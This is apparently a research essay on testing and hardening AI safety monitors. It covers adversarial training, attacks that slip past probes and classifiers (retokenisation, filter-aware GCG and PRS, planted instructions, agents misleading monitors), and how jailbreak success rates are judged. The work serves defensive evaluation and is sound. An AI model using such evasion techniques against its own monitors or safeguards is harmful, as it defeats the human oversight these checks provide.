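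For malware, the researchers also tried a feature-space attack called MoEvA2, with rules they derived from the Windows file format. All of its examples obeyed the rules, but a classifier hardened on them had a robust accuracy of 75.75%, slightly below that of the original classifier. So a feature vector can satisfy every written constraint and still be useless for training. MoEvA2 was also slow, taking 36 seconds per example.

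To explain the differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the changes that the attacks made. Cosine similarity measures whether two changes point in the same direction, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. For the size of a change they defined aggressiveness,

$$\frac{\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert}{\lVert x^{nn} - x \rVert},$$

where $x$ is the original input, $\hat{x}$ the adversarial one and $x^{nn}$ the nearest ordinary example that the classifier correctly puts in the class the attacker is aiming for. An aggressiveness of 1 means that the attack moved the input as far as that example.

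The changes made by unrealistic and realistic attacks had a similarity of 0.88 to 0.97 for botnets and about 0.9 for text, but only 0.39 for malware. The malware changes also differed greatly in size, with an aggressiveness of 0.02 for PGD and 42.26 for AIMED. On the Neris botnet data, both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one port.

Direction seems to matter, but direction and size do not predict protection very well. In the text experiments, the unrealistic changes closely matched the realistic ones in direction and size, yet they gave only partial protection. Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute this to coverage, since the synonym examples spread much more widely through the classifier's internal representation. On Neris, FENCE's changes were about four times as large as PGD's, yet hardening with PGD still protected completely. The three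 domains also used different classifiers and hardening procedures. In the malware experiment, the researchers had to compute the PGD examples on a neural network because a random forest has no gradient to follow, which may have made PGD look worse than it would on a classifier it could attack directly.

"Realistic" also means something different in each domain. FENCE produces feature vectors that real traffic could have, but does not produce the traffic itself. DeepWordBug counts as unrealistic because its misspellings are conspicuous. A spelling checker removed 87.4% of its successful examples, compared with 7.31% of TextFooler's. But anyone can send a chatbot a misspelled message, so for an AI monitor the text experiment compares two attacks that a user could carry out. It shows that training on misspellings gives limited protection against synonyms. Training on TextFooler did carry over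 to PWWS, another attack that uses synonyms, raising robust accuracy against it on the offensive tweets from 18.45% to 44.95%.

### Training on the effects of real changes

Later malware research keeps most of the speed of feature-space training by first working out which changes an attacker can make to a real program and how each change affects the features. Researchers then apply only those effects to the feature data, without building a program every time.

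In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) used realistic attacks to retrain a component of a commercial antivirus product that classifies reports of what a program did in a sandbox. The attacker could add entries to a report and replace most kinds of entry, but could not remove any, because removal could require rewriting the program. A reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error, looked for sequences of changes that evaded the classifier, and the researchers retrained the classifier 15 times on what the agent found. They edited the reports directly, which took 45 hours, because running every altered program would have taken about seven years on their equipment.

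With up to 1,000 changes allowed per report, the original classifier let 73.8% of attacks through. Hardening it on gradient-based changes lowered this only to 72.2%, while hardening it on feasible changes lowered it to 0% without reducing accuracy on ordinary programs. The researchers trained a new attacker from scratch for the final test, so the result is not specific to the old attacker. But the new attacker chose from the same list of changes, and the researchers ran only a handful of the altered programs to check them.

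In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the attacker does something new. They hardened seven Android malware detectors on two attacks that transplant code from harmless apps. The attack by Pierazzi and colleagues greedily picks whichever addition helps most, so it keeps using the same few additions. The REPLICANT attack learns by trial and error and tries many more combinations.

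| Detectors hardened on | Success of the greedy attack | Success of REPLICANT |
|---|---|---|
| The greedy attack | 35.6% | 62.4% |
| REPLICANT | 16.3% | 9.9% |

Both attacks are realistic and use the same pool of code fragments, so the difference comes from how varied the training examples were. This fits the weakness that Tong and colleagues found in detectors hardened on EvadeML. However, hardening on REPLICANT's more varied examples lowered the detectors' average F1 score, which reflects both missed malware and false alarms, from 80.4 to 74.8 in the first month of testing.

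The protection also covered only the changes the defenders knew about. When McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors with only half the code fragments, REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time when it was limited to that half and 91.3% of the time when it could use all of them.

Realistic examples can also be scarce. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that some malware files may have no evasive variant at all, which makes the size and variety of a training set hard to control. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) avoids the need for adversarial examples by restricting the detector. If the detector flags a program, it must also flag every program that an attacker can derive from it with a given set of changes, though this guarantee, too, covers only those changes.

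### Perturbations that no user could send

Before a language model processes a prompt, it converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. Users choose the tokens, so they can only produce embeddings that belong to some token. A developer with access to the model's parameters can add any numbers to the embeddings and use gradients to find the most damaging additions. Searching for damaging text is much slower. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes text attacks as often requiring too much computation to generate during training.

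Write $E(x)$ for the embeddings of a harmful request $x$, and $y$ for a harmful answer. In embedding-space adversarial training, the developer looks for the perturbation

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} \log p\big(y \mid E(x) + \delta\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ caps the change to each token's embedding. The developer then trains the model to refuse even when somebody adds $\delta^*$. Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations in the model's intermediate layers instead, as *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) explains. Both methods date from 2024, when Xhonneux and colleagues reported that perturbing embeddings made models considerably more robust to text attacks at a small fraction of the usual cost.

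Some theory helps explain why this carries over to text. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, derive an upper bound on a model's error under attacks on its actual input, and this bound falls as the embedding perturbations used in training get larger. Their proof covers a simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems, so it suggests a mechanism but gives no figure for a real chatbot.

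Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, measured how far the protection extends. They used text-only attacks on several versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and counted how many of 100 harmful requests each version answered under each attack. In the table, "fluent prompts" are natural-sounding texts that a diffusion language model generated to fit a harmful answer. The last column shows how many requests had at least one successful attack, where repeating the original request also counts as an attack.

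| Training | Optimised suffixes | Rewriting by an attacker model | Random variations | Fluent prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Embedding perturbations | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent perturbations | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| Embedding perturbations and optimised text | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Fluent prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
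| Fluent prompts with embedding perturbations | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

Training on perturbations that no user could send stopped most of the real-text attacks in the first three columns, including every random variation, but hardly helped against fluent prompts. Hu and colleagues argue that a perturbation stays near one training prompt, while a natural rewording can lie far from all of them. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit for latent training, which explores only local directions around the model's representations.

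The last two rows show that adding perturbations to varied text still helps. Random variations broke the model on 88% of requests without perturbations and on none with them. But the 36% in the bottom row probably makes the combined method look better than it is, because training and testing used the same technique for generating fluent prompts, although on different sets of requests. The model also complied with fewer harmless requests that sound dangerous (46%, down from 66%), and embedding perturbations alone had the same effect.

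Training on real text has become more practical. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models to ignore instructions planted in a document by a third party. For each training example, an attacker model tried 240 wordings against the current version of the model and kept the best. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors for a model with 8 billion parameters. Three kinds of attack not used in training succeeded 10.5% of the time on average, compared with 89.6% against an earlier defence trained on fixed templates. Part of the improvement came from a new training objective. Reusing the stored texts to train a model with 27 billion parameters, without a new search, protected it about as well, with the three attacks succeeding 9.2% of the time on average. Chen and colleagues also tried optimising embeddings instead of text but did not find it effective.

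These experiments trained a model to refuse requests or ignore planted instructions, and none of them trained a separate monitor to resist attacks. Similar training could be used on a classifier or probe, but whether it would improve robustness as much is an open question.

### What a cheap attack can be used for

Unrealistic attacks that are easy to generate are worth trying as training data. A short trial, followed by a test with realistic attacks, will usually show whether they help, because in the experiments by Dyrmishi and colleagues, an attack that did not help with a small number of examples did not help with a large number either. The results of Tong and of Hu suggest combining unrealistic and realistic examples, using perturbations to cover small variations and real constraints or varied real text to direct the training towards what attackers can do.

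Testing with an unrealistic attack could in principle give an upper bound on risk if, as with malware detectors, the attack permits every change a real attacker could cause and the search is exhaustive. Embedding perturbations around a given prompt leave out longer prompts, translations and complete rewordings, and a gradient search through a large neural network is not exhaustive. The bound can also be too loose to be useful. If the permitted changes are so broad that the attack always succeeds, the bound is 100%, and the developer learns nothing about how often real attackers would succeed.

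Tests with unrealistic attacks cannot show how often real attacks will succeed, and they can rank defences in the wrong order. A model trained on embedding perturbations would do very well when tested on more of them, but fluent text would still get past it on nearly nine requests in ten. To estimate the risk, testers need inputs that somebody could deliver to the monitor.

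## Which inputs can an attacker actually deliver to an AI monitor?

Someone attacking a malware detector has to turn a list of feature values back into a working file. Attacks on a monitor of a language model avoid much of this difficulty, because a message is already text and most attackers can write whatever they like. Some of the difficulty returns when testers attack the tokens or activations that a system computes from the text, because users cannot set those directly.

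### No original to stay close to

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found well over fifty papers on defences that used the same rules. The attacker gets a randomly drawn example $x$, adds a change $\delta$ no larger than some small limit $\epsilon$, and wins if the classifier is wrong about $x + \delta$. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody can notice, and found no convincing case. An attacker may prefer a subtle change because it is easier to deny or takes longer to discover, but will use an obvious one if the subtle one fails.

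Gilmer and colleagues proposed sorting attacks by what the attacker may submit.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given example with a change nobody can notice | No convincing case found |
| A given example with any change that preserves its content | Streaming a boxing match illegally past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks real to a person | A disguise that fools face recognition while guards are watching |
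| Anything that carries certain content | Spam, malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

A user who wants harmful help from a chatbot is in much the same position as a spammer. The message has to convey a request that the guarded model can understand, but the user can choose everything else about it. Researchers who take a harmful request from a benchmark and cap the number of words an attacker may change impose a limit that no user faces. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a software toolkit for attacking language models, likewise describes limits on closeness to an original input as having no natural counterpart for these models.

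Tests under such a limit can miss very easy attacks. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then available against small changes to images of handwritten digits. When they changed only the background and left the digit readable, the defended classifier failed every time. Drawing random lines across the image caused an error after a median of six queries. In the simplest attack they describe, the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified examples until the classifier gets one wrong. For a monitor, this amounts to asking the harmful question plainly, which worked 8.58% of the time against the probe that Kramár and colleagues chose. If hardening makes a classifier worse on ordinary inputs, it makes this attack more effective.

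Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, partly disagreed in notes he added to it. He considered research on small changes useful as basic science that might later matter for security. He also argued that the number of inputs a classifier gets wrong matters less than how easily an attacker can find an error and repeat it. That seems right for monitors, because one wording that works every time is more useful to an attacker than thousands of isolated errors.

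### Who writes what the monitor reads

A monitor's input usually combines text from several people and programs. For a monitor built on a language model, or a probe inside one, write the processing as

$$\varphi(c, u, d, a) = h\Big(E\big(\mathrm{enc}(g(c, u, d, a))\big)\Big),$$

where $c$ is the developer's instructions, $u$ the user's messages, $d$ the documents and tool results, and $a$ whatever the guarded model has written. The function $g$ joins these into one string, $\mathrm{enc}$ splits the string into tokens, $E$ looks up an embedding for each token, and $h$ stands for the layers that compute the activations. This is a feature mapping in the malware researchers' sense, with text in place of a file. An attacker controls part of what goes into $g$ and none of the steps after it.

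| Adversary | Writes | Influences indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| User of a chat product | Messages and uploaded files | The model's answers |
| Developer who rents access | Instructions, messages and, on some services, earlier answers | The model's next answer |
| Third party | A web page, email or file | What the agent does after reading it |
| The agent itself | Actions and reasoning text | The tool results its actions produce |

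Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) note in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* that a chat user cannot write the beginning of the model's reply, remove the developer's instructions or alter the chat template, the fixed formatting that marks where each turn starts and ends. Developers often have more freedom. The interfaces that *AdversariaLLM* describes let them supply messages for every role in the conversation, including the model's own earlier turns, but they do not control how the service joins those messages into a string.

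An attacker can deliver inputs to an output monitor indirectly, by persuading the guarded model to write them. Attackers had to do this to get coded replies past Anthropic's earlier output classifier. A tester who types such replies in by hand skips the persuasion and lets the attacker write the model's output directly, which users can't do.

None of these adversaries normally sets token IDs, embeddings or activations directly. An agent computes the activations that a probe reads, but it has no interface for writing chosen values into them. A successful attack on a probe's activations therefore doesn't show whether any text would evade the probe. Even if no text produces exactly the altered values, an attacker only needs some text that scores below the threshold, and one might exist.

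### Token sequences that no text produces

Some token sequences are impossible to send even though every token in them is valid. They are the closest parallel to feature vectors that match no working file.

A tokeniser splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and gives each piece a number. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, builds this vocabulary from single characters. It repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large body of text, adding each merged pair as a new piece, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*). The shorter pieces stay in the vocabulary, so the same word can usually be built in several ways.

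In the paper's example, the vocabulary contains the 26 letters and the pieces "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". These tokens can spell "revolution" in nine ways, including as a single token, as "re", "v", "ol" and "ution", and as ten separate letters. The tokeniser follows fixed rules and always returns the single token, called the canonical tokenisation, so someone who types "revolution" cannot get any of the other eight.

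Let $\mathrm{dec}$ be the function that turns tokens back into text. For any text $x$, encoding and then decoding returns the original, so $\mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(x)) = x$. The reverse often fails. A token sequence $v$ is reachable, meaning that some text produces it, exactly when

$$\mathrm{enc}(\mathrm{dec}(v)) = v.$$

If some text $x$ produces the sequence $v$, then decoding $v$ gives $x$ and encoding $x$ gives $v$ again, so $\mathrm{enc}(\mathrm{dec}(v)) = v$. Conversely, if $\mathrm{enc}(\mathrm{dec}(v)) = v$, then $\mathrm{dec}(v)$ is a text that produces $v$. If no text produces $v$, an attacker who sends $\mathrm{dec}(v)$ delivers $\mathrm{enc}(\mathrm{dec}(v))$ instead. Similarly, a malware author who cannot build a file with a certain vector has to use a vector that a real file has. Building and testing an altered program can take minutes, whereas checking a sequence takes a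 fraction of a second and gives an exact answer, so testers have little reason to omit it.

Checking whether text can produce a given token sequence is still easy to get wrong. Many automated attacks search over token IDs directly. GCG, the best known, uses gradients to choose a string of tokens that follows a harmful request. Earlier tools checked that string by decoding and re-encoding it on its own. In a real conversation, its first characters may merge with the end of the request, or its last ones with the chat template, which changes the tokens on both sides of the boundary. Like the side-effect features of malware, these merges are an unintended result of fitting the attacker's piece into a valid whole.

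*AdversariaLLM* reports a stricter check that tokenises the whole conversation at once. Across 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidate prompts, it rejected 56.4% of candidates, compared with 54.7% for an existing tool, a difference the paper rounds to 2%. In 94% of runs, the existing tool accepted at least one candidate that was impossible to send. Such candidates made up about 4% of those it accepted on average, and as many as 15% in some cases. The overall rejection rate may be more striking, since more than half of the candidates the search proposed did not correspond to any text.

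Counting unreachable sequences as successes makes a model look less safe than it is, but other token mistakes make it look safer, so a tester who handles tokens carelessly cannot assume that the result is conservative. A tester who misplaces a space or omits the end-of-turn marker optimises the attack for an input that the model will never receive, and the attack then does badly on the real one. With all its tokenisation corrections applied, *AdversariaLLM* measured attack success up to 28% higher on some models than older tools did, using the same attack, requests and model weights.

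These runs attacked models that refuse requests, but monitors built on language models also tokenise their input. A prompted monitor places the text under review next to its own instructions, which creates new boundaries. A separate monitor may also use a different tokeniser from the guarded model. In that case, testers who search for an attack over the monitor's tokens have to convert the result to text and tokenise it again to find out what the guarded model will receive.

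In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) tested how much unreachable tokens can change a monitor's result. They trained a linear probe on the activations of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, to separate harmful from harmless prompts. They then changed how 63 harmful prompts were split into tokens, without changing the text.

| Tokenisation of the same harmful prompts | Share the probe classified as harmful |
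|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% |
| Random splits | 60.3% |
| Splits found by an adversarial search | 31.7% |

The probe failed even though the search was trying to make the model comply, not to fool the probe. A tester who submits token numbers directly would report that the probe misses two thirds of attacks. But users who can only type would get the canonical splits, and the probe missed none of these prompts when they were split that way. The experiment covers one model and a small set of prompts, so the gap may be a different size for the probes that companies use.

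Wolf and colleagues note that the attack requires control over token numbers, which limits it to open-weight models and services that accept token numbers as input. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can choose the tokens, but they can also run the model without a monitor. The attack therefore matters mainly for hosted services that accept token numbers. These services could block it by decoding the input to text and tokenising it again.

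Training on token sequences that an attacker can't deliver may still be worthwhile. Wolf and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B to behave the same however its prompt was split into tokens. Random spelling errors, which anyone can send, made the original model give unsafe answers to 19.5% of harmful prompts. After training with either of two methods, the model did so for at most 1%, even though the training included no misspellings. This fits the earlier finding that training on impossible inputs can help against possible ones.

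An agent is unusual because it produces tokens directly. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) gives examples in which a model's output tokens differ from those produced by retokenising the finished text. A separate monitor that receives the text reads the new tokens, while a probe running as the agent writes reads activations for the original ones. Testing that probe on saved text could therefore give it slightly different inputs from those it receives in use. The difference is probably small for most models, since they rarely write non-canonical tokens, meaning tokens that retokenising would change. Wolf and colleagues measured a rate below 0.1% in models whose training had kept the output canonical.

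### When the text has to look natural

Language processing researchers have disagreed for years about whether adversarial text must read naturally. The 2019 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* argued that practical attacks must be unnoticeable and preserve grammar and meaning. It accepted conspicuous changes only for making a model more robust.

Many published attacks fail that standard. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people whether two leading synonym attacks preserved the meaning of a text. On a scale where 4 means "agree" and 5 "strongly agree", TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the other attack 2.70. When the researchers tightened TextFooler's rules until its output satisfied human judges, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. The hardening experiments on text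 used the original TextFooler as their realistic attack.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a much larger survey, with 378 participants and nine attacks that change words in reviews. Participants recognised 60.3% of the altered texts as computer-altered. They also put 28.14% in a different class from the original, for instance reading a positive review as negative. Some of that is ordinary disagreement, since they also misjudged 11.22% of unaltered reviews. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that such attacks are impractical wherever people are involved, because fake news or a phishing email has to convince its reader after it gets past the filter.

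*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao et al., 2022) argues that someone who posts abuse wants the insult to be understood and the post to stay up, and has no reason to hide that the wording is odd. Such attackers usually learn only whether a post passed, and methods that need many queries are of little use to them.

The disagreement is largely about who reads the text. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people who download a pirated document know it has been altered and do not care. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish human viewers who cooperate with the attacker from neutral ones and from guards whom the attacker must fool. A user seeking harmful help from a chatbot both writes the message and reads the answer, so the user has no recipient to deceive. If only a machine reads the message in between, it can be as strange as the user likes, provided the guarded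 model understands it. A test that allowed only natural-sounding text would leave out attacks that such a user can make, so a fall from 80% to 20% under that rule would not reassure a chatbot's operator.

The plausibility of an adversarial message starts to matter when a person reads it. In most systems, reviewers see a conversation only after a monitor has flagged it, so no one will see a message that scores below every threshold, however absurd it looks, unless the operator also reviews a random sample. When a flag does lead to review, an odd-looking message gives the reviewer a reason to investigate. If the system blocks the answer until someone has checked it, the attacker has to fool that person. If the check comes a day later, the attacker already has the answer and risks losing the account, so plausibility affects how often the attacker can repeat the attack more than whether it works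 once.

When a stranger plants instructions in an email, the recipient may read them before the agent does. If the agent processes the inbox unattended, people may not see the email until something has gone wrong. When an agent tries to mislead its monitor, developers who read its transcripts could notice strange reasoning text even if the monitor gives it a low suspicion score. In both cases, a tester needs to know how people use the system before deciding whether to require attacks to use natural text.

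Software can also check for naturalness. Boreiko and colleagues built a filter from counts of neighbouring token pairs in about a trillion tokens of text. For each stretch of eight tokens $w_1, \dots, w_8$, it computes the perplexity

$$\left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7},$$

where $P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})$ is the estimated probability that $w_n$ follows $w_{n-1}$. Rare pairs make it large. The researchers set the limit so that 99.9% of ordinary text passes, which corresponds to a false positive rate of 0.1%.

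The filter stopped the original versions of GCG and PRS, a random-search attack. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted both to avoid rare token pairs, giving the attacker full knowledge of the filter. Averaged over ten open models, the adapted PRS succeeded 82% of the time with the filter, compared with 89% for the original without it. For GCG, the success rate fell from 28% to 24%. The effect varied by model, and on Llama 2 7B the success rate of PRS fell from 82% to 63%. A filter of this kind therefore hinders attackers who know about it only modestly, and much less than those who don't. Unlike a human reviewer, it checks only which tokens occur together, so a fluent request for something terrible passes easily.

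### What happens to the text on the way

Software may clean, shorten, split or add formatting to text before it reaches the monitor. Similarly, an altered malware file must survive any filtering the defender does first. Text is easy to filter. According to *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022), simple normalisation, which converts unusual characters to standard ones, is enough to detect some attacks that alter individual characters. The paper also describes a collection of more than 600,000 alterations from human-written text, which gives testers a better idea of what real users do than a researcher's guesses would.

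Some defences go further and replace the text. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) presents a model that learns to rewrite an input to remove adversarial changes before a classifier reads it, so the classifier never receives the attacker's exact words. Rewriting could also change what a harmless message means or remove the detail that made a harmful one recognisable, so it needs testing on both kinds of message.

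Suppose a system applies processing $A$ to text before it reaches the monitor, and processing $B$ before it reaches the guarded model. The monitor scores $A(x)$ and the guarded model answers $B(x)$. A tester who feeds the raw text $x$ to the monitor measures $s(x)$, a score the deployed system may never compute. The test makes the monitor look weaker than it is if $A$ would have removed the attacker's changes, and stronger than it is if $A$ would have discarded something the monitor needed.

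Differences between $A$ and $B$ can themselves be a weakness, because the monitor judges a different text from the one the model acts on. Length limits are a common source of them. A monitor with a shorter limit than the guarded model receives only part of a long conversation, and a monitor that checks an answer in batches has to judge each batch before it receives the next. Testers can also easily introduce a mismatch by accident. *AdversariaLLM* found model packages that cut long inputs inconsistently because of wrong length settings, and others with chat templates that differed from the developer's own. Some templates insert the current date, so the same message produces different inputs on different days.

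The toolkit stores the full token sequence the model received at each step, including the template. Testers of a monitor would need to record its input separately from the guarded model's and send attacks through the interface that a user, a stranger or an agent would use.

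## Does an input that gets past the monitor still serve the attacker's purpose?

Malware must still work after it is disguised, and a disguised request to a chatbot helps an attacker only if the guarded model interprets it correctly and gives a useful answer. This is harder to check for text than for malware. Testers can run a program in a sandbox to see whether it still contacts its author's server, but checking whether laboratory instructions are correct takes expertise that most testers don't have.

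A user who wants harmful help succeeds only if the monitor does not flag the attempt, the model complies with the request, the answer is actually harmful, and the answer is good enough to use. A published success rate may refer to any of these conditions.

### One test, four success rates

Suppose testers make 100 attempts to get harmful help from a guarded model, and 40 pass the monitor. A judge calls 30 of the answers harmful, mostly because the model did not refuse. Experts then read those 30 and find that 15 are actually harmful, while the rest are vague, irrelevant or obviously made up. Nine of the 15 are accurate and complete enough to use.

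| What counts as a success | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor did not flag the attempt | 40 | 40% |
| The judge decided that the model had complied | 30 | 30% |
| The answer was really harmful | 15 | 15% |
| The answer was good enough to use | 9 | 9% |

The usable share is the product of the shares that survive each step:

$$0.40 \times 0.75 \times 0.50 \times 0.60 = 0.09.$$

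Only the first factor describes the monitor. If a new version of the guarded model made all 15 harmful answers usable, the attacker's yield would rise from 9% to 15% even though the monitor hadn't changed. Testers also can't safely measure the factors in separate experiments and multiply them, because the attempts that pass the monitor may be the most heavily disguised ones, which the model may answer worst.

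Attacks on agents go through similar steps, but they end in an action, which is easier to check than an answer. *WASP*, a benchmark of planted instructions for agents that browse the web, found that attacks partially succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but even the best agents often failed to finish what the attacker wanted. The paper calls this "security by incompetence". *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) used the same benchmark and counted an attack as successful if it diverted the agent from the user's task, whether or not the attacker's goal was met. This looser definition suits the paper because its proposed defence blocked every attack even by that standard, but success rates measured this way would be a poor estimate of how often attackers get what they want.

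### What judges count as harmful

Testers usually let an automated judge decide what is harmful, and few define harm first. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers that tested language models by attacking them. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge.

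Wan and colleagues then ran eight automated judges from these papers on the same answers. For 520 answers from Llama 3 8B, the attack's success rate was 1.9% according to a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, 7.7% according to OpenAI's moderation tool, and 5.0% according to Wan's own labels. The classifier had missed many answers to requests for fake news and fake reviews. The moderation tool, which read each answer without the request, had flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Llama 3 was more robust than Llama 2 according to the classifier and less robust according to the moderation tool, although Wan's labels showed little difference.

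Judges sometimes disagreed without either side being mistaken. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence and two others treated it as parody. Under Wan's labelling guideline, an answer to a request about weapons or hacking counted as harmful if it gave steps, even if the steps would not work, but fake news counted only if it could plausibly do harm. A single success rate therefore combined compliance for some requests with plausible harm for others.

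The measured success rate also depends on the cutoff. One judge scored answers from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

### How often judges are wrong

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels on a much larger set of attacks. The researchers used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to run five attacks on four open models with about 1 to 32 billion parameters. The attacks ranged from repeating the plain request to automated searches. People labelled only the answers that a first judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and hired people to label another 4,272, for a total of 6,642, though one passage of the paper gives 6,442.

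The labels run from 1 for an outright refusal to 5 for full compliance, and anything from 3 up counts as harmful. They do not measure whether an answer is correct, so malicious code that would never run can still get a 5. The paper puts the harmful share at 78%, but it counts 1,437 harmful answers and 5,205 harmless ones, which makes the share 22%. The counts are probably right, since the paper notes that more harmful labels were rarer. In that case, the first judge was wrong about nearly four in five of the answers it flagged.

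To test four other judges, the researchers selected 2,746 of these answers, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. They looked at three kinds of change that might confuse a judge:

| What changes | Effect on the judges |
|---|---|
| The attacked model | On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B |
| The attack | On Llama 3.1 8B, the judge JailJudge ranked a harmful answer above a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack |
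| The request | Keeping only the 41 easiest requests raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%, from an average over all requests that the paper gives as both 53% and 57% |

The last figure looks somewhat better than it should, because the researchers picked the 41 requests using the same labels. Combining the judges did not help much, since they tended to make the same mistakes. When all the other judges misjudged an answer, the remaining one was usually wrong too.

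These results seem to conflict with *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), which tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. The best judge, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores each one, agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time on one set and 95.2% on the other. The HarmBench classifier, which did little better than chance in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, was right 88.3% of the time on the first set.

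Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of answers. The first of Mu's sets includes refusals, which are easy to judge, whereas *A Coin Flip for Safety* kept only answers that one judge had already called harmful. Its "coin flip" result therefore applies to hard cases, not to everything a judge reads. On Mu's other set, which leaves out refusals, one judge had an accuracy of 85.5% but a precision of only 64.7%, meaning that about a third of the answers it called harmful were not. Only 73 of the 330 answers in that set were harmful, so a judge that called everything harmless would have been 78% accurate. Precision falls when real successes are rare, which is also why most of a monitor's flags can be false.

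### Correcting for the judge

Attacks that try many times are especially likely to benefit from a judge's mistakes. Best-of-N, one of the five attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, sends up to 10,000 random variations of each request, and testers usually count a request as broken if the judge flags any of the answers. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would produce about ten false flags in 10,000 tries, so the attack would almost certainly count as a success even if every answer were harmless.

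The researchers corrected for this by multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \text{reported rate} \times \frac{\text{correct flags}}{\text{all flags}}.$$

In the invented test, this lowers the judge's 30% to 15%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* highlights a comparison in which Best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack before the correction and the lowest after it.

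This correction can be too severe for two reasons. It ignores harmful answers that the judge missed, which the study could not measure because nobody labelled the unflagged answers. It can also understate the success of an attack that produces several flagged answers to the same request. If 22% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten flagged answers is harmful is $1 - 0.78^{10}$, or about 92%. Errors on the same request are unlikely to be independent, so the real chance is probably lower. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

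A fuller correction uses both kinds of error. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the rate that a judge will report on average as

$$\text{reported rate} = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. In their example, attacks on two systems succeed equally often, 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. It nevertheless reports 60% for one system and 46% for the other. This would happen if, say, its TPR and FPR were 90% and 30% on the first system and 76% and 16% on the second.

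Solving for the true rate gives

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{reported rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this type, with a confidence interval. The correction works well only if the judge is reasonably good. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when TPR and FPR are close together, small errors in estimating them cause large errors in the corrected rate, and that using the same estimates for two different models can rank them in the wrong order. A judge that is right 55% of the time on a balanced set has a TPR only ten percentage points above its FPR, so an error of one point in the reported rate shifts the corrected rate by ten. No formula can make the results reliable when the judge is close to guessing, so it is worth the extra work to have people label a sample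 of the answers from each attack and model.

### The jailbreak tax

Correcting the judge does not show whether the answers are good. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) found early on that many apparent jailbreaks produced hallucinated answers. Testers need questions with known answers to measure quality, and such questions are scarce for topics like weapons.

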